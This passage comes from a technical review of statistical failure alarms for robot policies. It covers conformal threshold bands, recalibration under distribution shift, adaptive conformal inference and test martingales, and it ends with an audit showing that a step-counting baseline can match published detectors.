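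One alternative is to set s(t) to the standard deviation of the shape rollouts at each step. Diquigiovanni and colleagues propose another that is less sensitive to outliers. It discards roughly the share α of shape rollouts with the largest deviations from the mean, then sets s(t) to the largest absolute deviation among the rest. With fewer than 1/α − 1 shape rollouts, the method keeps them all. They prove that with enough data its band is no larger than the one with constant modulation.

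They compared the three choices on simulated curves with α = 10%, using half of the curves to set the band's shape and half to set its width. The table gives the average area between the band's edges for curves that vary much less in the middle than elsewhere. A smaller area means a stricter band with the same guarantee.

| Curves | Constant | Standard deviation | Largest deviation after trimming |
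|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.142 | 0.165 | 0.185 |
| 198 | 0.127 | 0.109 | 0.120 |
| 1,998 | 0.125 | 0.106 | 0.117 |

With only nine shape curves, constant modulation worked best, because so few curves give an unreliable estimate of how the spread changes. With 99 curves, both alternatives gave smaller bands than constant modulation. When about 6% of the curves were outliers that varied widely in the middle, the trimmed version gave the smallest band for 198 and 1,998 curves. Consistent with this pattern, Xu and colleagues used the trimmed version for all their simulated tasks and constant modulation for most of their physical ones.

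Data-driven modulation can also make thresholds too loose when the shape rollouts agree closely at some step. Suppose every rollout starts from nearly the same pose, so s(t) is 0.01 at the first step and 1 later on. A width rollout that is only 0.1 above the mean at the first step has a scaled deviation of 10. If that value becomes k, the later thresholds lie 10 above the mean and the alarm detects almost nothing. A lower limit on s(t) prevents this, and it doesn't affect the bound if it is chosen before looking at the width rollouts.

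A threshold that changes over time can also rise above the highest possible score. Park and colleagues apply a one-sided band to their failure classifier because a fixed threshold does not account for how the classifier's scores normally change over a rollout. Those scores lie between 0 and 1, so the alarm cannot fire at any step where the threshold is above 1.

*Conformal Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Data* (2021) extends the band, including modulation that depends on α, to several curves at once. An engineer could use this to calibrate an observation score and an action score together, by taking each width rollout's largest scaled deviation over both scores. If the alarm fires when either score crosses its threshold, its false-alarm rate would then be at most α. Calibrating each score separately at level α would give a bound of 2α.

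### Separate thresholds at each step

A simpler approach calibrates each step separately, setting γ_t from the scores at step t alone. This limits the false alarm rate to about α at any one step, but not over the whole rollout.

Diquigiovanni and colleagues measured the effect by taking the 5% and 95% quantiles at each point of their simulated curves. This band should contain 90% of new curves at any one point. For the type of curve in the table above, a band built from 1,998 curves contained only 23% of new curves over their whole length. For smoother curves with the same spread everywhere, it contained 67%. The conformal bands contained 90% in both cases. More data cannot raise the quantile band's coverage to 90%, because the quantiles are correct for each point separately, while a curve has to stay inside the band at every point. The simulated curves behind the 23% figure depend on 13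 independent random numbers. If each had a 90% chance of staying inside, all 13 would do so with probability 0.9^13, or 25%, close to the measured 23%.

Römer and colleagues' per-step threshold is a quantile in their main text, but their appendix gives the formula

γ_t = μ(t) + z·σ(t),

where σ(t) is the standard deviation of the calibration scores at step t and z is the 1 − α quantile of the standard normal distribution, 1.64 for α = 5%. This has the same form as a conformal band with σ(t) as the modulation. The difference is that z comes from a normal distribution at a single step, while k comes from the largest deviations of whole rollouts. With 50 independent, normally distributed steps, a 5% false-alarm rate per rollout would require a multiplier of about 3.1. Correlated steps would need less, but calibration finds the right value without any assumption about the correlation.

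### The comparison in FIPER

Römer and colleagues tested three types of threshold with FIPER and its AND rule. The table shows averages across their five tasks and α values from 1% to 10%.

| Threshold | Detection rate | True-negative rate | Balanced accuracy | Detection time | TWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal band | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Constant | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
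| Per step | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

The band detected 13 percentage points more of the failures than the constant threshold did, but also flagged 3 points more of the successful rollouts. One would expect this improvement from a threshold that is stricter in quiet phases, although the band's alarms came no earlier.

The per-step threshold, which FIPER uses for its headline results, detected the most failures and gave the earliest alarms. Römer and colleagues argue that conformal thresholds are better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them, because they are more conservative. But the per-step threshold also flagged 35% of successful rollouts, compared with 16% for the band, and the two had the same balanced accuracy. The comparison used the same α for each threshold, although their false-alarm rates differed greatly. Raising α for the band until it also flagged 35%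 of successes would show whether the per-step threshold has a better shape or is merely lower. FIPER's proven bound on false alarms covers the band and the constant threshold, but not the per-step threshold used for the headline results.

Even with the band, the alarm flagged 16% of successes, which is above the permitted rate, but the bound does not cover the novel conditions in these tests. The paper's success rates imply that only about 270 of the roughly 720 successful test rollouts took place under familiar conditions, none of them on the two physical tasks. The excess is much larger under the OR rule, where the band flagged 82% of successes and the constant threshold 57%, although the bound for two separately calibrated scores would be at most 20%. These rates show how the alarms behave when conditions change, but they cannot confirm or refute the guarantee for familiar conditions.

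In Römer and colleagues' main comparison of seven detectors, four had the highest TWA with a constant threshold, three with a per-step threshold, and none with the band. They note that a constant threshold raises fewer false alarms in new situations, where the policy may complete parts of the task in a different order or at a different speed.

### STAC with a band

STAC scores disagreement between successive plans and normally compares a running sum of those scores with a constant threshold. Xu and colleagues replaced this threshold with a band in an ablation, a test that changes one part of a system at a time. The table gives weighted accuracy, which counts the rarer outcome more heavily, and average times in simulation steps.

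| Task | Accuracy, constant | Accuracy, band | Detection, constant | Detection, band | Successful rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.38 | 0.76 | 352 | 119 | 151 |
| Square, camera moved | 0.63 | 0.64 | 373 | 118 | 195 |
| Transport | 0.43 | 0.45 | 655 | 313 | 469 |
| Transport, camera moved | 0.72 | 0.46 | 638 | 241 | 484 |
| Toolhang | 0.26 | 0.37 | 662 | 295 | 480 |
| Toolhang, camera moved | 0.47 | 0.50 | 675 | 304 | 505 |
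| Can | 0.31 | 0.22 | 384 | 306 | 116 |
| Can, camera moved | 0.26 | 0.05 | 386 | 208 | 116 |

Xu and colleagues count 13 improvements in 16 comparisons of the band with the constant threshold. Detection time improved in all eight of its comparisons, but accuracy improved in only five of eight, and average accuracy was 0.43 with both thresholds. With the constant threshold, the average alarm in every setting came after a typical successful rollout would have ended. With the band, it came before that point in all but the two Can settings.

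The band therefore made STAC much faster but no more accurate overall. On Can with the camera moved, it made STAC nearly useless. Weighted accuracy there depends mostly on the detection rate, so a value of 0.05 means the alarm detected at most about 7% of failures.

### Bands built from too few rollouts

A band needs more successful rollouts than a constant threshold because some rollouts set the band's shape, and only the others, which set its width, count toward the bound on false alarms. With 19 successful rollouts, an engineer can bound a constant threshold's false-alarm rate at 5%. If the engineer uses seven of them to set a band's shape, the lowest bound possible with the remaining 12 is 1/13, or 7.7%.

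Xu and colleagues set α to 5%, which requires at least 19 width rollouts. In simulation, they had at least 523 per task for the flow-matching policy and 70 for the diffusion policy. On the physical robots, three of their eight bands used 23 width rollouts, but the other five used 12, 13, 14, 14 and 18. The corrected rank would have made these five thresholds infinite, but the paper uses an ordinary 95% quantile, which is always finite. Even if that quantile was the largest of the 12 values in the smallest set, the bound for that set was 7.7%, not 5%. Xu and colleagues also noticed that changing α had little effect on the physical robots, because with so few rollouts the quantile stayed the same for small values of α.

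To save rollouts, the engineer could take the shape from human demonstrations that the detector has not trained on and use every successful policy rollout for the width. The bound would hold even if μ(t) and s(t) were inaccurate, as long as the engineer fixed them before using the width rollouts. But if people work faster than the policy or produce lower scores, the band will fit less well and the alarm will detect fewer failures.

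*Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) describes a detector that tracks the gripper and the objects in a scene as moving points. One of its two scores measures how far each path lies from the nearest expert path and how much the objects' movements relative to each other differ from normal. The other measures errors in predicting where the objects will go. Both scores use a band with constant modulation, calibrated on human demonstrations not used to build the detector. The paper states that its quantile lacks the finite-sample correction, that this matters with a few tens of width rollouts, and that readers should treat the stated level as approximate.

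Rolland and colleagues also report that α was not matched in practice, but they give the share of normal steps flagged, which was 0.2% to 3% at α = 5% and 10% to 15% at α = 99%. Because α limits the share of successful rollouts with at least one alarm, the share of flagged steps should usually be much lower. An alarm that went off once in every successful rollout of 50 steps would flag only 2% of the steps. These figures therefore don't show whether the calibration holds.

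In Rolland and colleagues' main result, the calibrated path-based score had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.68 on one dataset and 0.64 on the other, compared with 0.22 and 0.33 for the best earlier methods. This coefficient measures agreement between alarms and true labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They computed it for single steps and averaged it over values of α from 80% to 95%, at which the band allows false alarms in most successful rollouts. The result is good evidence that the score distinguishes normal steps from faulty ones, but it doesn't show how well the alarm would work if it had to let most successful rollouts finish. The score also did well at low values of α, from 5% to 15%, where its coefficient reached 0.85 on a table-setting task.

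### Rollouts of unequal length

Diquigiovanni and colleagues assume that all curves cover the same interval, but successful rollouts end when the task is done. On Square, they averaged 151 steps with a standard deviation of 20. Few therefore last beyond step 200, so there is almost no calibration data for the second half of a rollout that runs to the 400-step limit.

The estimates become unreliable even before the data run out. If ten shape rollouts last between 15 and 24 decision points and only two reach the 23rd, the mean and spread at that point come from two slow rollouts. The mean can also jump when a rollout ends and drops out of the average. Repeating each rollout's last score until the longest one finishes avoids these jumps, but that score comes from a completed task, such as a nut resting on the peg, while a slow rollout at the same step may still be carrying the nut.

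The engineer has to choose a rule for steps after the last calibration step. Rolland and colleagues keep the threshold at its last value. Switching the alarm off would miss every failure that becomes visible later, and stopping every rollout that runs past that point would make the decision depend only on elapsed time. The bound is compatible with any of these rules if the engineer chooses the rule using only the shape rollouts and applies it to the width rollouts over their full length. It can fail if the engineer cuts the width rollouts off where the shape rollouts end, because a slow success could then trigger a false alarm during steps that the calibration did not count.

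Differences in speed also blur the shape of the band. If the score always peaks when the gripper closes, but the gripper closes anywhere between the 5th and 12th decision, the mean curve has a low, wide hump instead of a sharp peak. Each rollout's score then rises well above the mean when its gripper closes, which increases k and raises the threshold throughout. Diquigiovanni and colleagues simulated the limiting case. They shifted each curve sideways by a random amount, so that the values had the same distribution at every point, and modulation gave no advantage over a constant width.

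Stretching all rollouts to the same length would align their phases in the calibration data, but the current rollout's final length is unknown while the alarm is running. The alarm would have to estimate progress from the robot's observations, for instance by finding the most similar moment in the demonstrations, as FIDeL does. If the engineer fixes that matching rule before calibration, the threshold can depend on the estimated phase instead of elapsed time, and each width rollout still contributes one value, its largest deviation, to the ranking.

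## When deployment no longer resembles calibration

The bound on false alarms applies only to new successful rollouts that are exchangeable with the calibration rollouts. A deployed robot rarely stays in the calibration conditions for long. After a change, an engineer can recalibrate, reweight the old data or adjust the threshold as false alarms occur. A separate test can show when conditions have changed. All of these methods need information that ordinary calibration doesn't require.

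### What breaks exchangeability

A new scene is the most obvious cause. Different lighting, a moved camera or an unfamiliar towel changes the images and therefore the scores, even if the policy still performs well. A new task usually changes the scores more. When Park and colleagues tested RND with the flow-matching policy π0, its balanced accuracy was 0.71 on tasks the detector had been trained on and 0.52, close to chance, on new ones.

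An updated policy can break exchangeability even if its encoder stays the same. For example, a policy that approaches the nut from another angle produces images that the old policy never produced. If the new policy moves more smoothly and gets lower anomaly scores, false alarms become rarer, but the old threshold is too high and the alarm misses more failures.

Hardware wear changes the scores gradually. As the gripper's pads lose friction, the nut may hang at a slightly larger tilt each week, and there is no particular day when the calibration stops being valid.

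The people who respond to alarms also change the data. After an alarm, an operator might tidy the table, so the next rollout starts from an easier scene. When a rollout is stopped, no one sees how it would have ended. Suppose the robot stays the same and an engineer recalibrates every week with α = 5%, using only successful rollouts that ran to the end. The alarm has already removed the highest-scoring 5% of successes, so the new threshold cuts off 5% of the remainder. After ten updates, the alarm would interrupt 1 − 0.95^11, or 43%, of the rollouts that would have succeeded.

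### Two kinds of alarm after a change

Suppose someone replaces the white towel with a green one, and the alarm starts to fire more often. The alarm may be stopping rollouts that would have failed, as intended, or rollouts that would have succeeded. The higher alarm rate alone doesn't show which, and the bound no longer limits the number of false alarms.

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) tested a novelty detector on 105 simulated drives in which painted lines on the road misled a self-driving car. The detector correctly flagged the lines as unusual in all 105 drives, but the car crashed in only 69, so the other 36 alarms would be false if the detector were used to detect crashes.

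### A threshold for each setting

The simplest fix is to collect new successful rollouts and calibrate again. Xu and colleagues compared this with keeping the original threshold. In simulation, the original thresholds still worked well after they moved the camera. On the physical robots, most scores became less accurate when the towel started crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula, or when the robot had to wipe the spill with a green towel. The original thresholds sometimes flagged most rollouts, so the true-negative rate fell close to zero.

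Xu and colleagues reply that many of these successes were of poor quality, with slow or jittery motion, and suggest that such rollouts should perhaps count as failures. This is plausible for jittery motion, which may damage objects even when the task succeeds. But a green towel changes the images however well the robot moves, so a high score doesn't prove that the execution was bad. People who haven't seen the scores could rate the successful rollouts to check whether the flagged ones were worse. Without such a check, relabelling flagged successes as failures would make almost any novelty detector look accurate.

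Thresholds calibrated in the new setting worked better, but collecting the successful rollouts they require takes effort. Xu and colleagues used 17 successes with the crumpled towel, where the policy succeeded about 58% of the time, so collecting them would take about 29 attempts on average. For the green towel with the diffusion policy, 20 successes at a 52% success rate would take about 38. Each set of attempts would also produce a dozen or more failures, which could help train or test the detector.

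Xu and colleagues based this comparison on few rollouts, 20 per setting for the new thresholds and up to 50 for the original ones. With the green towel and the diffusion policy, only nine of the 20 rollouts succeeded, so each one changes the true-negative rate by 11 percentage points. Separate thresholds also require the robot or a person to recognise which setting the robot is in.

Pooling rollouts from several settings avoids that requirement, but the bound then applies only to the average over the mixture. If 90% of successful rollouts come from the original setting and 10% from a new one, an alarm could flag none in the original setting and half in the new one, and still have an overall false-alarm rate of 5%.

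### Training and calibrating on altered cases

An engineer can also prepare for changes before they happen. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) alters a robot's tasks by adding distracting objects to the scene, rephrasing the instruction, or both. It then reruns the policy, unchanged, and adds the resulting rollouts to the data used to train and calibrate the hidden-state classifier from *SAFE*.

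On the physical robot with π0, the altered cases increased the number of successful calibration rollouts from 14 to 23. Rajaprakash and colleagues then tested the alarm under larger changes, including new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. Their main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct. The table shows F1 averaged over values of α from 10% to 90%. π0-FAST is a variant of π0.

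| Method | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, physical | π0-FAST, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every rollout | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| *SAFE* | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Altered cases in training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Altered cases in calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Altered cases in both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The altered cases helped in all four settings, but on the physical robot with π0 even the best version had a lower F1 than flagging every rollout. Flagging everything can get a high F1 when failures are common, because F1 doesn't count successes that are correctly left unflagged. It scored 0.73 here, which implies that about 58% of those test rollouts failed.

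The average also includes many impractical values of α, since an alarm at α = 50% may interrupt half of all successes. At α = 5% on the physical robot with π0, *SAFE* had an F1 of 0.15. Altering only the training data raised it to 0.41, altering only the calibration data lowered it to 0.13, and altering both gave 0.24. Successful rollouts under altered conditions probably score higher, which raises the threshold and makes the alarm miss more failures. That may be acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms, but F1 doesn't show whether the false-alarm rate came closer to α.

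Rajaprakash and colleagues also measured the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate as α varied. With altered cases in both training and calibration, this area rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 on the physical robot and from 0.59 to 0.80 for OpenVLA in simulation. The area covers only the part of the curve that the tested thresholds reach, so it isn't comparable with an ordinary ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

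Simulation can supply some of the data. A classifier trained on simulated rollouts and calibrated on altered physical ones averaged an F1 of 0.52 on the physical robot, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated only on physical rollouts. Adding more alterations, such as new lighting and table textures, generally gave worse results than using only distracting objects and rephrased instructions. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee, and that detection may still get worse under changes the altered cases don't represent.

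### Reweighting the calibration rollouts

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced, restores the bound for one kind of change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe its two assumptions. For an alarm, let x be the conditions at the start of a rollout, such as the lighting. How common each x is may change, but successful rollouts with the same x must have the same distribution of scores as before. The engineer must also know, or estimate very accurately, the ratio

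w(x) = (probability of x among new successes) / (probability of x among calibration successes).

Each calibration rollout i then receives the share

w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_N) + w(x_new)),

and the new rollout receives the share w(x_new) divided by the same sum. The threshold is the lowest calibration maximum at which the shares of all rollouts with equal or lower maxima add up to at least 1 − α. If they never reach 1 − α, the threshold is infinite. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal threshold.

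Suppose 24 of 30 calibration rollouts took place in bright light and 6 in dim light, but new successes are split evenly between the two. Dividing the new proportions by the calibration proportions gives weights of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for bright rollouts and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for dim ones. The calibration weights sum to 30. A new rollout in dim light raises the total to 32.5, and its share is 2.5/32.5, or 7.7%. The calibration shares add up to 92.3%, which is less than the 95% needed for a finite threshold at α = 5%, so the alarm can't fire. In bright light, the new rollout's share is 2.0%, so the threshold is finite. The six dim rollouts are too few to support a 5% bound when they have to represent half of all successes.

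Reweighting can't help with a green towel that never appeared during calibration, because there is no calibration rollout with that towel to weight more heavily. It also can't correct for worn hardware, where the scene looks the same but leads to different scores. The ratio is very hard to estimate if x is a whole camera image instead of a simple label such as "dim".

A cruder repair is to assume a limit on how much the distribution can change. If no event differs in probability by more than 3 percentage points between old and new successes, a threshold calibrated at 2% keeps the false-alarm rate within 5%. This requires 49 calibration rollouts instead of 19, and the 3-point limit can't be checked from the calibration data.

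### Adjusting α after each error

Gibbs and Candès drop all assumptions about how the data change and adjust the threshold from observed errors. Applied to whole rollouts, their method works as follows. Let err_n be 1 if the n-th successful rollout triggered a false alarm and 0 if it didn't. The engineer starts with α_1 = α, sets each threshold at level α_n, and updates

α_(n+1) = α_n + λ(α − err_n),

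where λ is a step size. After a false alarm, α_n falls and the threshold rises. After a success without an alarm, α_n rises slightly. With α = 5% and λ = 0.02, a false alarm takes α_n from 0.05 to 0.031, and each quiet success adds 0.001, so it takes 19 of them to return to 0.05.

The guarantee follows from the update rule. If α_n falls below 0, the threshold is infinite, so no false alarm can occur and α_n must rise again. If it exceeds 1, every rollout triggers an alarm and α_n must fall. It therefore always stays between −λ and 1 + λ. Adding up T updates gives

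|share of false alarms − α| ≤ (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT).

This guarantee holds for any sequence of scores, but only for the long-run average. With α = 5% and λ = 0.05, the right side is 20/T, so guaranteeing an average within one percentage point of the target requires 2,000 successful rollouts. With λ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, it requires 19,100. A larger λ reduces the number of rollouts required but makes the threshold less stable.

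The average false-alarm rate can also be correct when the alarm is of little use. Suppose the calibration set stays at 19 rollouts and α is 5%. Any α_n below 5% then makes the threshold infinite. If the first rollout triggers a false alarm, the alarm stays off for the next 19 successes, whatever the step size, and misses every failure in between, even though one false alarm in 20 successes is exactly the permitted rate.

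*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) reports a related criticism, that the original method gives no guarantee for any particular value of α_n. In tests on real data, the paper's refined method had an error rate near the 10% target at almost all values of α_n, but these tests don't guarantee that result.

#### The feedback it needs

Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on daily forecasts of how much stock prices would vary. The true value for every forecast became available each day. The adaptive method performed well on all 12 stocks they examined, while a fixed one failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

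A robot alarm has no such automatic feedback, because stopping a rollout hides whether it would have succeeded. If every stopped rollout counts as a correct alarm, err_n is always zero, and the threshold keeps falling until the alarm stops almost everything. If they all count as false alarms, the alarm becomes less sensitive just when new conditions cause more failures. The operator could let a random sample of flagged rollouts continue under supervision, if that is safe, and use their outcomes to estimate how many alarms are false.

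Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, avoid the problem by measuring an error that doesn't require anyone to judge whether the task succeeded. Their system uses a world model to predict a vector that describes the next scene, then compares it a fraction of a second later with the vector computed from the actual image. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent prediction errors into a radius around the next prediction. A safety filter then looks for the most dangerous state within that radius and switches to a safe policy if that state is too dangerous.

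In one simulated test, a car drove over a slippery area that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in the 1,500 training runs. Disagreement within an ensemble of predictors stayed low, even though the predictions were wrong. The observed prediction error rose, so the filter steered the car away from an obstacle that it hit with earlier filters. RND might also miss such a change, because its score matches ensemble disagreement for very wide networks.

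Cao and Bansal cap the radius at a maximum calibrated on whole runs. Their guarantee limits the share of steps at which the prediction error exceeds the radius, but the cap again requires the assumption that new runs are exchangeable with old ones. The guarantee is also loose for short runs. With a target of 10%, a step size of 0.05 and a run of 200 steps, the adaptation term alone adds 9.5 percentage points to the permitted share.

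### Testing whether conditions have changed

With a threshold calibrated per rollout, false alarms keep adding up for as long as the robot works. For operation without a fixed end, a test martingale can instead limit the chance that a false alarm ever occurs. It combines conformal p-values, which measure how unusual each new score is. With N calibration scores,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (N + 1).

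If there are 99 calibration scores and the new score is higher than all of them, p is 0.01. Under exchangeability, the chance that p is at most 0.01 is no more than 1%, and the corresponding bound holds for any other level.

A single small p-value is weak evidence when there are thousands of them. The martingale works like a gambler who bets that the p-values will be small. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and multiplies it after each p-value by

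b(p) = 0.5/√p.

If p is uniform between 0 and 1, the average of b(p) is 1, so the game is fair. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the money unchanged and a p-value of 1 halves it. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so two in a row turn 1 unit into 25.

Ville's inequality limits the chance that a gambler in a fair game ever reaches a given level of wealth. Suppose many gamblers start with 1 unit and stop if they reach 20. Their average wealth can't exceed 1, so at most one in 20 can do so. An alarm that fires when the martingale reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever firing while the data remain exchangeable.

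This alarm reacts slowly after a long quiet period. With uniform p-values, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.19 per bet on average. The game is still fair, because occasional large wins balance the losses of most gamblers. After 50 ordinary p-values, a typical gambler has about 0.00006 units left and needs eight p-values of 0.01 in a row to reach 20, while a new gambler needs two. Restarting the bet regularly speeds up detection, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so the 5% limit no longer holds over unlimited time.

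#### When the 5% limit holds

The bet must be fair at every point, given everything that happened before. Consecutive steps of one rollout violate this condition. If a rollout has slightly unusual lighting, ten successive images may each have a p-value of 0.01. The martingale would reach 5^10, or almost 10 million, although all ten p-values are low because of the same lighting.

Computing one p-value per rollout, from its highest score, avoids this problem if the rollouts are exchangeable. Each new maximum should be ranked against the calibration maxima and the maxima of all earlier new rollouts, which makes the ranks independent if there are no ties. Comparing every rollout with the same fixed calibration set isn't strictly valid, because if the calibration scores happen to be low, all later p-values will be too small.

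Such a test shows that conditions have changed, but detecting failures within each rollout still requires a separate threshold. If a change makes every p-value about 0.1, the martingale reaches 20 after seven rollouts. The calibration data for this test should include failed rollouts, or ordinary failures will look like a change in conditions. An engineer can also combine evidence within a rollout by computing the martingale at every step, but should then set its threshold as for any other score, from the highest value it reaches in each held-out successful rollout.

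### Martingales on a simulated road

Cai and Koutsoukos built two detectors that combine p-values from camera images. They acknowledge that correlation between successive images makes an ordinary martingale grow even under familiar conditions. One detector therefore uses only a sliding window of recent images, which it scores with a network trained to map familiar images close to a single point. The other uses an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images. This detector generates several variations of the current image, computes a p-value for each from the reconstruction error, and feeds the logarithm of the resulting martingale into a CUSUM.

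Neither approach makes the p-values independent. Successive images in a window remain correlated, and all variations of one image share whatever is unusual about it. In one ordinary drive, a speed-limit sign raised the score because the autoencoder reconstructed it badly.

The main test was a simulated emergency brake that estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images. The training images included light rain. Heavier rain in the simulator changed only the images, but it could cause errors in the estimated distance that led to a collision. Cai and Koutsoukos ran 108 drives in familiar weather and 92 in which the rain became heavier than in training. Depending on the settings, the detectors raised zero to two false alarms, detected all 92 changes, and took 0.6 to 1.0 seconds to respond on average.

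These are good results, but they don't test the 5% limit, because Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds by searching for settings with a short delay. For the sliding-window detector, the log-martingale thresholds ranged from 8 to 17. If these are natural logarithms, the martingale had to reach between about 3,000 and 24 million to trigger the alarm. With independent p-values, a threshold of 20 would be enough to guarantee the 5% limit.

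### CODiT and the order of images

*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) scores short clips to detect faults that no single image reveals, such as a frozen camera. It alters normal clips, for example by doubling the speed, shuffling the frames or reversing their order, and trains a network to recognise which change was made. The network makes larger errors on unusual clips. When the camera has frozen, shuffling or reversing the frames changes nothing, so the network can't tell the two apart.

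CODiT repeats this with n randomly chosen changes, which gives n p-values for one clip, and combines them by Fisher's method. With t as the product of the p-values, the combined value is

t × (1 + (−ln t) + (−ln t)²/2! + … + (−ln t)^(n−1)/(n−1)!).

With Fisher's method, two p-values of 0.01 give t = 0.0001 and a combined value of 0.0001 × (1 + 9.21), or about 0.001. The martingale turns the same two p-values into 25, which corresponds to a probability of 1/25, or 0.04. The martingale gives weaker evidence because the engineer can check it after every observation, whereas Fisher's method requires the number of p-values to be fixed in advance.

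Kaur and colleagues take only one calibration clip from each recorded drive to keep the clips independent. Their false-alarm bound covers a single clip, and they note that a sequence of clips would need a new calibration set for each one. The proof also treats a clip's n p-values as independent, although an unusual but harmless clip can lower all of them together. In practice, the false-alarm rate per clip was close to the permitted rate on average when they calibrated on about 862 overlapping clips, and well below it when they used 14 independent clips.

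Kaur and colleagues compared CODiT with Cai and Koutsoukos's autoencoder detector on simulated drives. The table gives the ROC-AUC for telling familiar clips from unfamiliar ones.

| Condition | CODiT | Cai and Koutsoukos |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.997 | 0.520 |
| Snow | 0.967 | 0.532 |
| Night | 0.989 | 0.509 |

The older detector was close to chance here, although it had detected every case of heavy rain in its designers' own tests. A novelty score that works for one visual change may therefore fail for another. CODiT also detected frozen cameras and skidding cars better than an earlier method based on apparent motion between frames. On walking data from 16 healthy people and 27 patients with neurological diseases, its ROC-AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.76 for a simpler baseline. However, the calibration data came from only five people. Computing each p-value takes about 0.003 seconds, so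 the 20 used in the driving tests take about 0.06 seconds per clip.

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), which shares five authors with the earlier CODiT, argues for monitoring safety directly instead of novelty. Its monitor predicts a car's future path and checks whether that path would break a written safety rule, such as avoiding obstacles. Adaptive conformal prediction sets the margin of error, and the predictor continues to learn so that the margin doesn't become too wide. The tests used a small race car among fixed obstacles and a race car among moving ones. The monitor detected most collisions in time, with a smaller loss of precision than other methods, even under unfamiliar conditions.

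The monitor can soon check each prediction against the car's actual path, feedback that an alarm for whole rollouts lacks. Using the same approach for a robot arm would require a rule that a program can check from predicted motion. Such a rule is easy to write for staying 10 cm from a wall but hard to write for folding a towel neatly.

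## Whether alarms detect failure or elapsed time

Even a random alarm can have a balanced accuracy above 0.5, because successful rollouts stop early while failed ones often run to the time limit. A detector that only counts steps can do much better. On Square, an alarm that always fires at the 26th decision would catch every failure that runs to the 50-decision limit and interrupt few successes, without using the camera or the policy.

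The detection rate counts such an alarm as correct, however late it comes. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in simulated manipulation tasks, where all 262 failures ran to the time limit. A score that only counted action chunks separated failures from successes perfectly (ROC-AUC 1.000). Another score counted the chunks since the gripper last moved more than 1 cm. Its ROC-AUC was 0.979 over whole rollouts but 0.637 over an early part of each one. Some of that drop is natural, since many robots may not have stalled yet, but it shows how much rollout length can add to a score.

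### A ceiling from rollout lengths alone

Li and colleagues derive the highest balanced accuracy that any step-counting alarm can reach. Let F_S(τ) be the share of successful rollouts that have ended by step τ, and F_F(τ) the same share for failures. An alarm at step τ flags exactly the rollouts that are still running, so

TPR = 1 − F_F(τ) and TNR = F_S(τ).

Balanced accuracy is therefore ½(1 + F_S(τ) − F_F(τ)). It is highest at the step where the gap between the two shares is largest. With D⁺ for that largest gap, the ceiling is

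½(1 + D⁺).

Suppose four successes last 12, 15, 18 and 30 steps, and four failures last 20, 40, 40 and 40.

| Alarm after step | Failures flagged | Successes left alone | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.625 |
| 18 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.875 |
| 20 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.875 |

The largest gap is 0.75, so the ceiling is 0.875. Timestep-wise accuracy (TWA) gives late alarms less credit. Under TWA, the best fixed step in this example is 18, and the ceiling is only 0.64.

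The ceiling can be computed from the lengths and outcomes of the test rollouts, without a detector. A detector that exceeds it must be using something besides elapsed time. A detector below it may be too, but its accuracy alone can't prove that. Li and colleagues computed the ceiling for 25 sets of rollouts released with FIPER, SAFE and Sentinel, the system that includes STAC. It was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. In the other four, most successful rollouts also ran to the time limit, so length was a poor predictor of the outcome.

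### A clock in FIPER's pipeline

The ceiling assumes that someone picks the best step after seeing the test rollouts. To test a clock without that advantage, Li and colleagues' *EgoOddball* audit (November 2026) used the number of steps so far as a score and put it through FIPER's own procedure, with the same windows, calibration rollouts, threshold types, values of α and rule for choosing settings. They also ran FIPER's official code on the released rollouts with five random seeds, and reproduced FIPER's published accuracy and TWA to within 0.05 on all five tasks.

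| Task | Balanced accuracy, FIPER | Balanced accuracy, clock | Balanced accuracy, ceiling | TWA, FIPER | TWA, clock | TWA, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.759 | 0.542 | 0.511 | 0.520 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.992 | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.646 |
| Push-T | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.554 | 0.525 | 0.570 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.676 | 0.498 | 0.522 |
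| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

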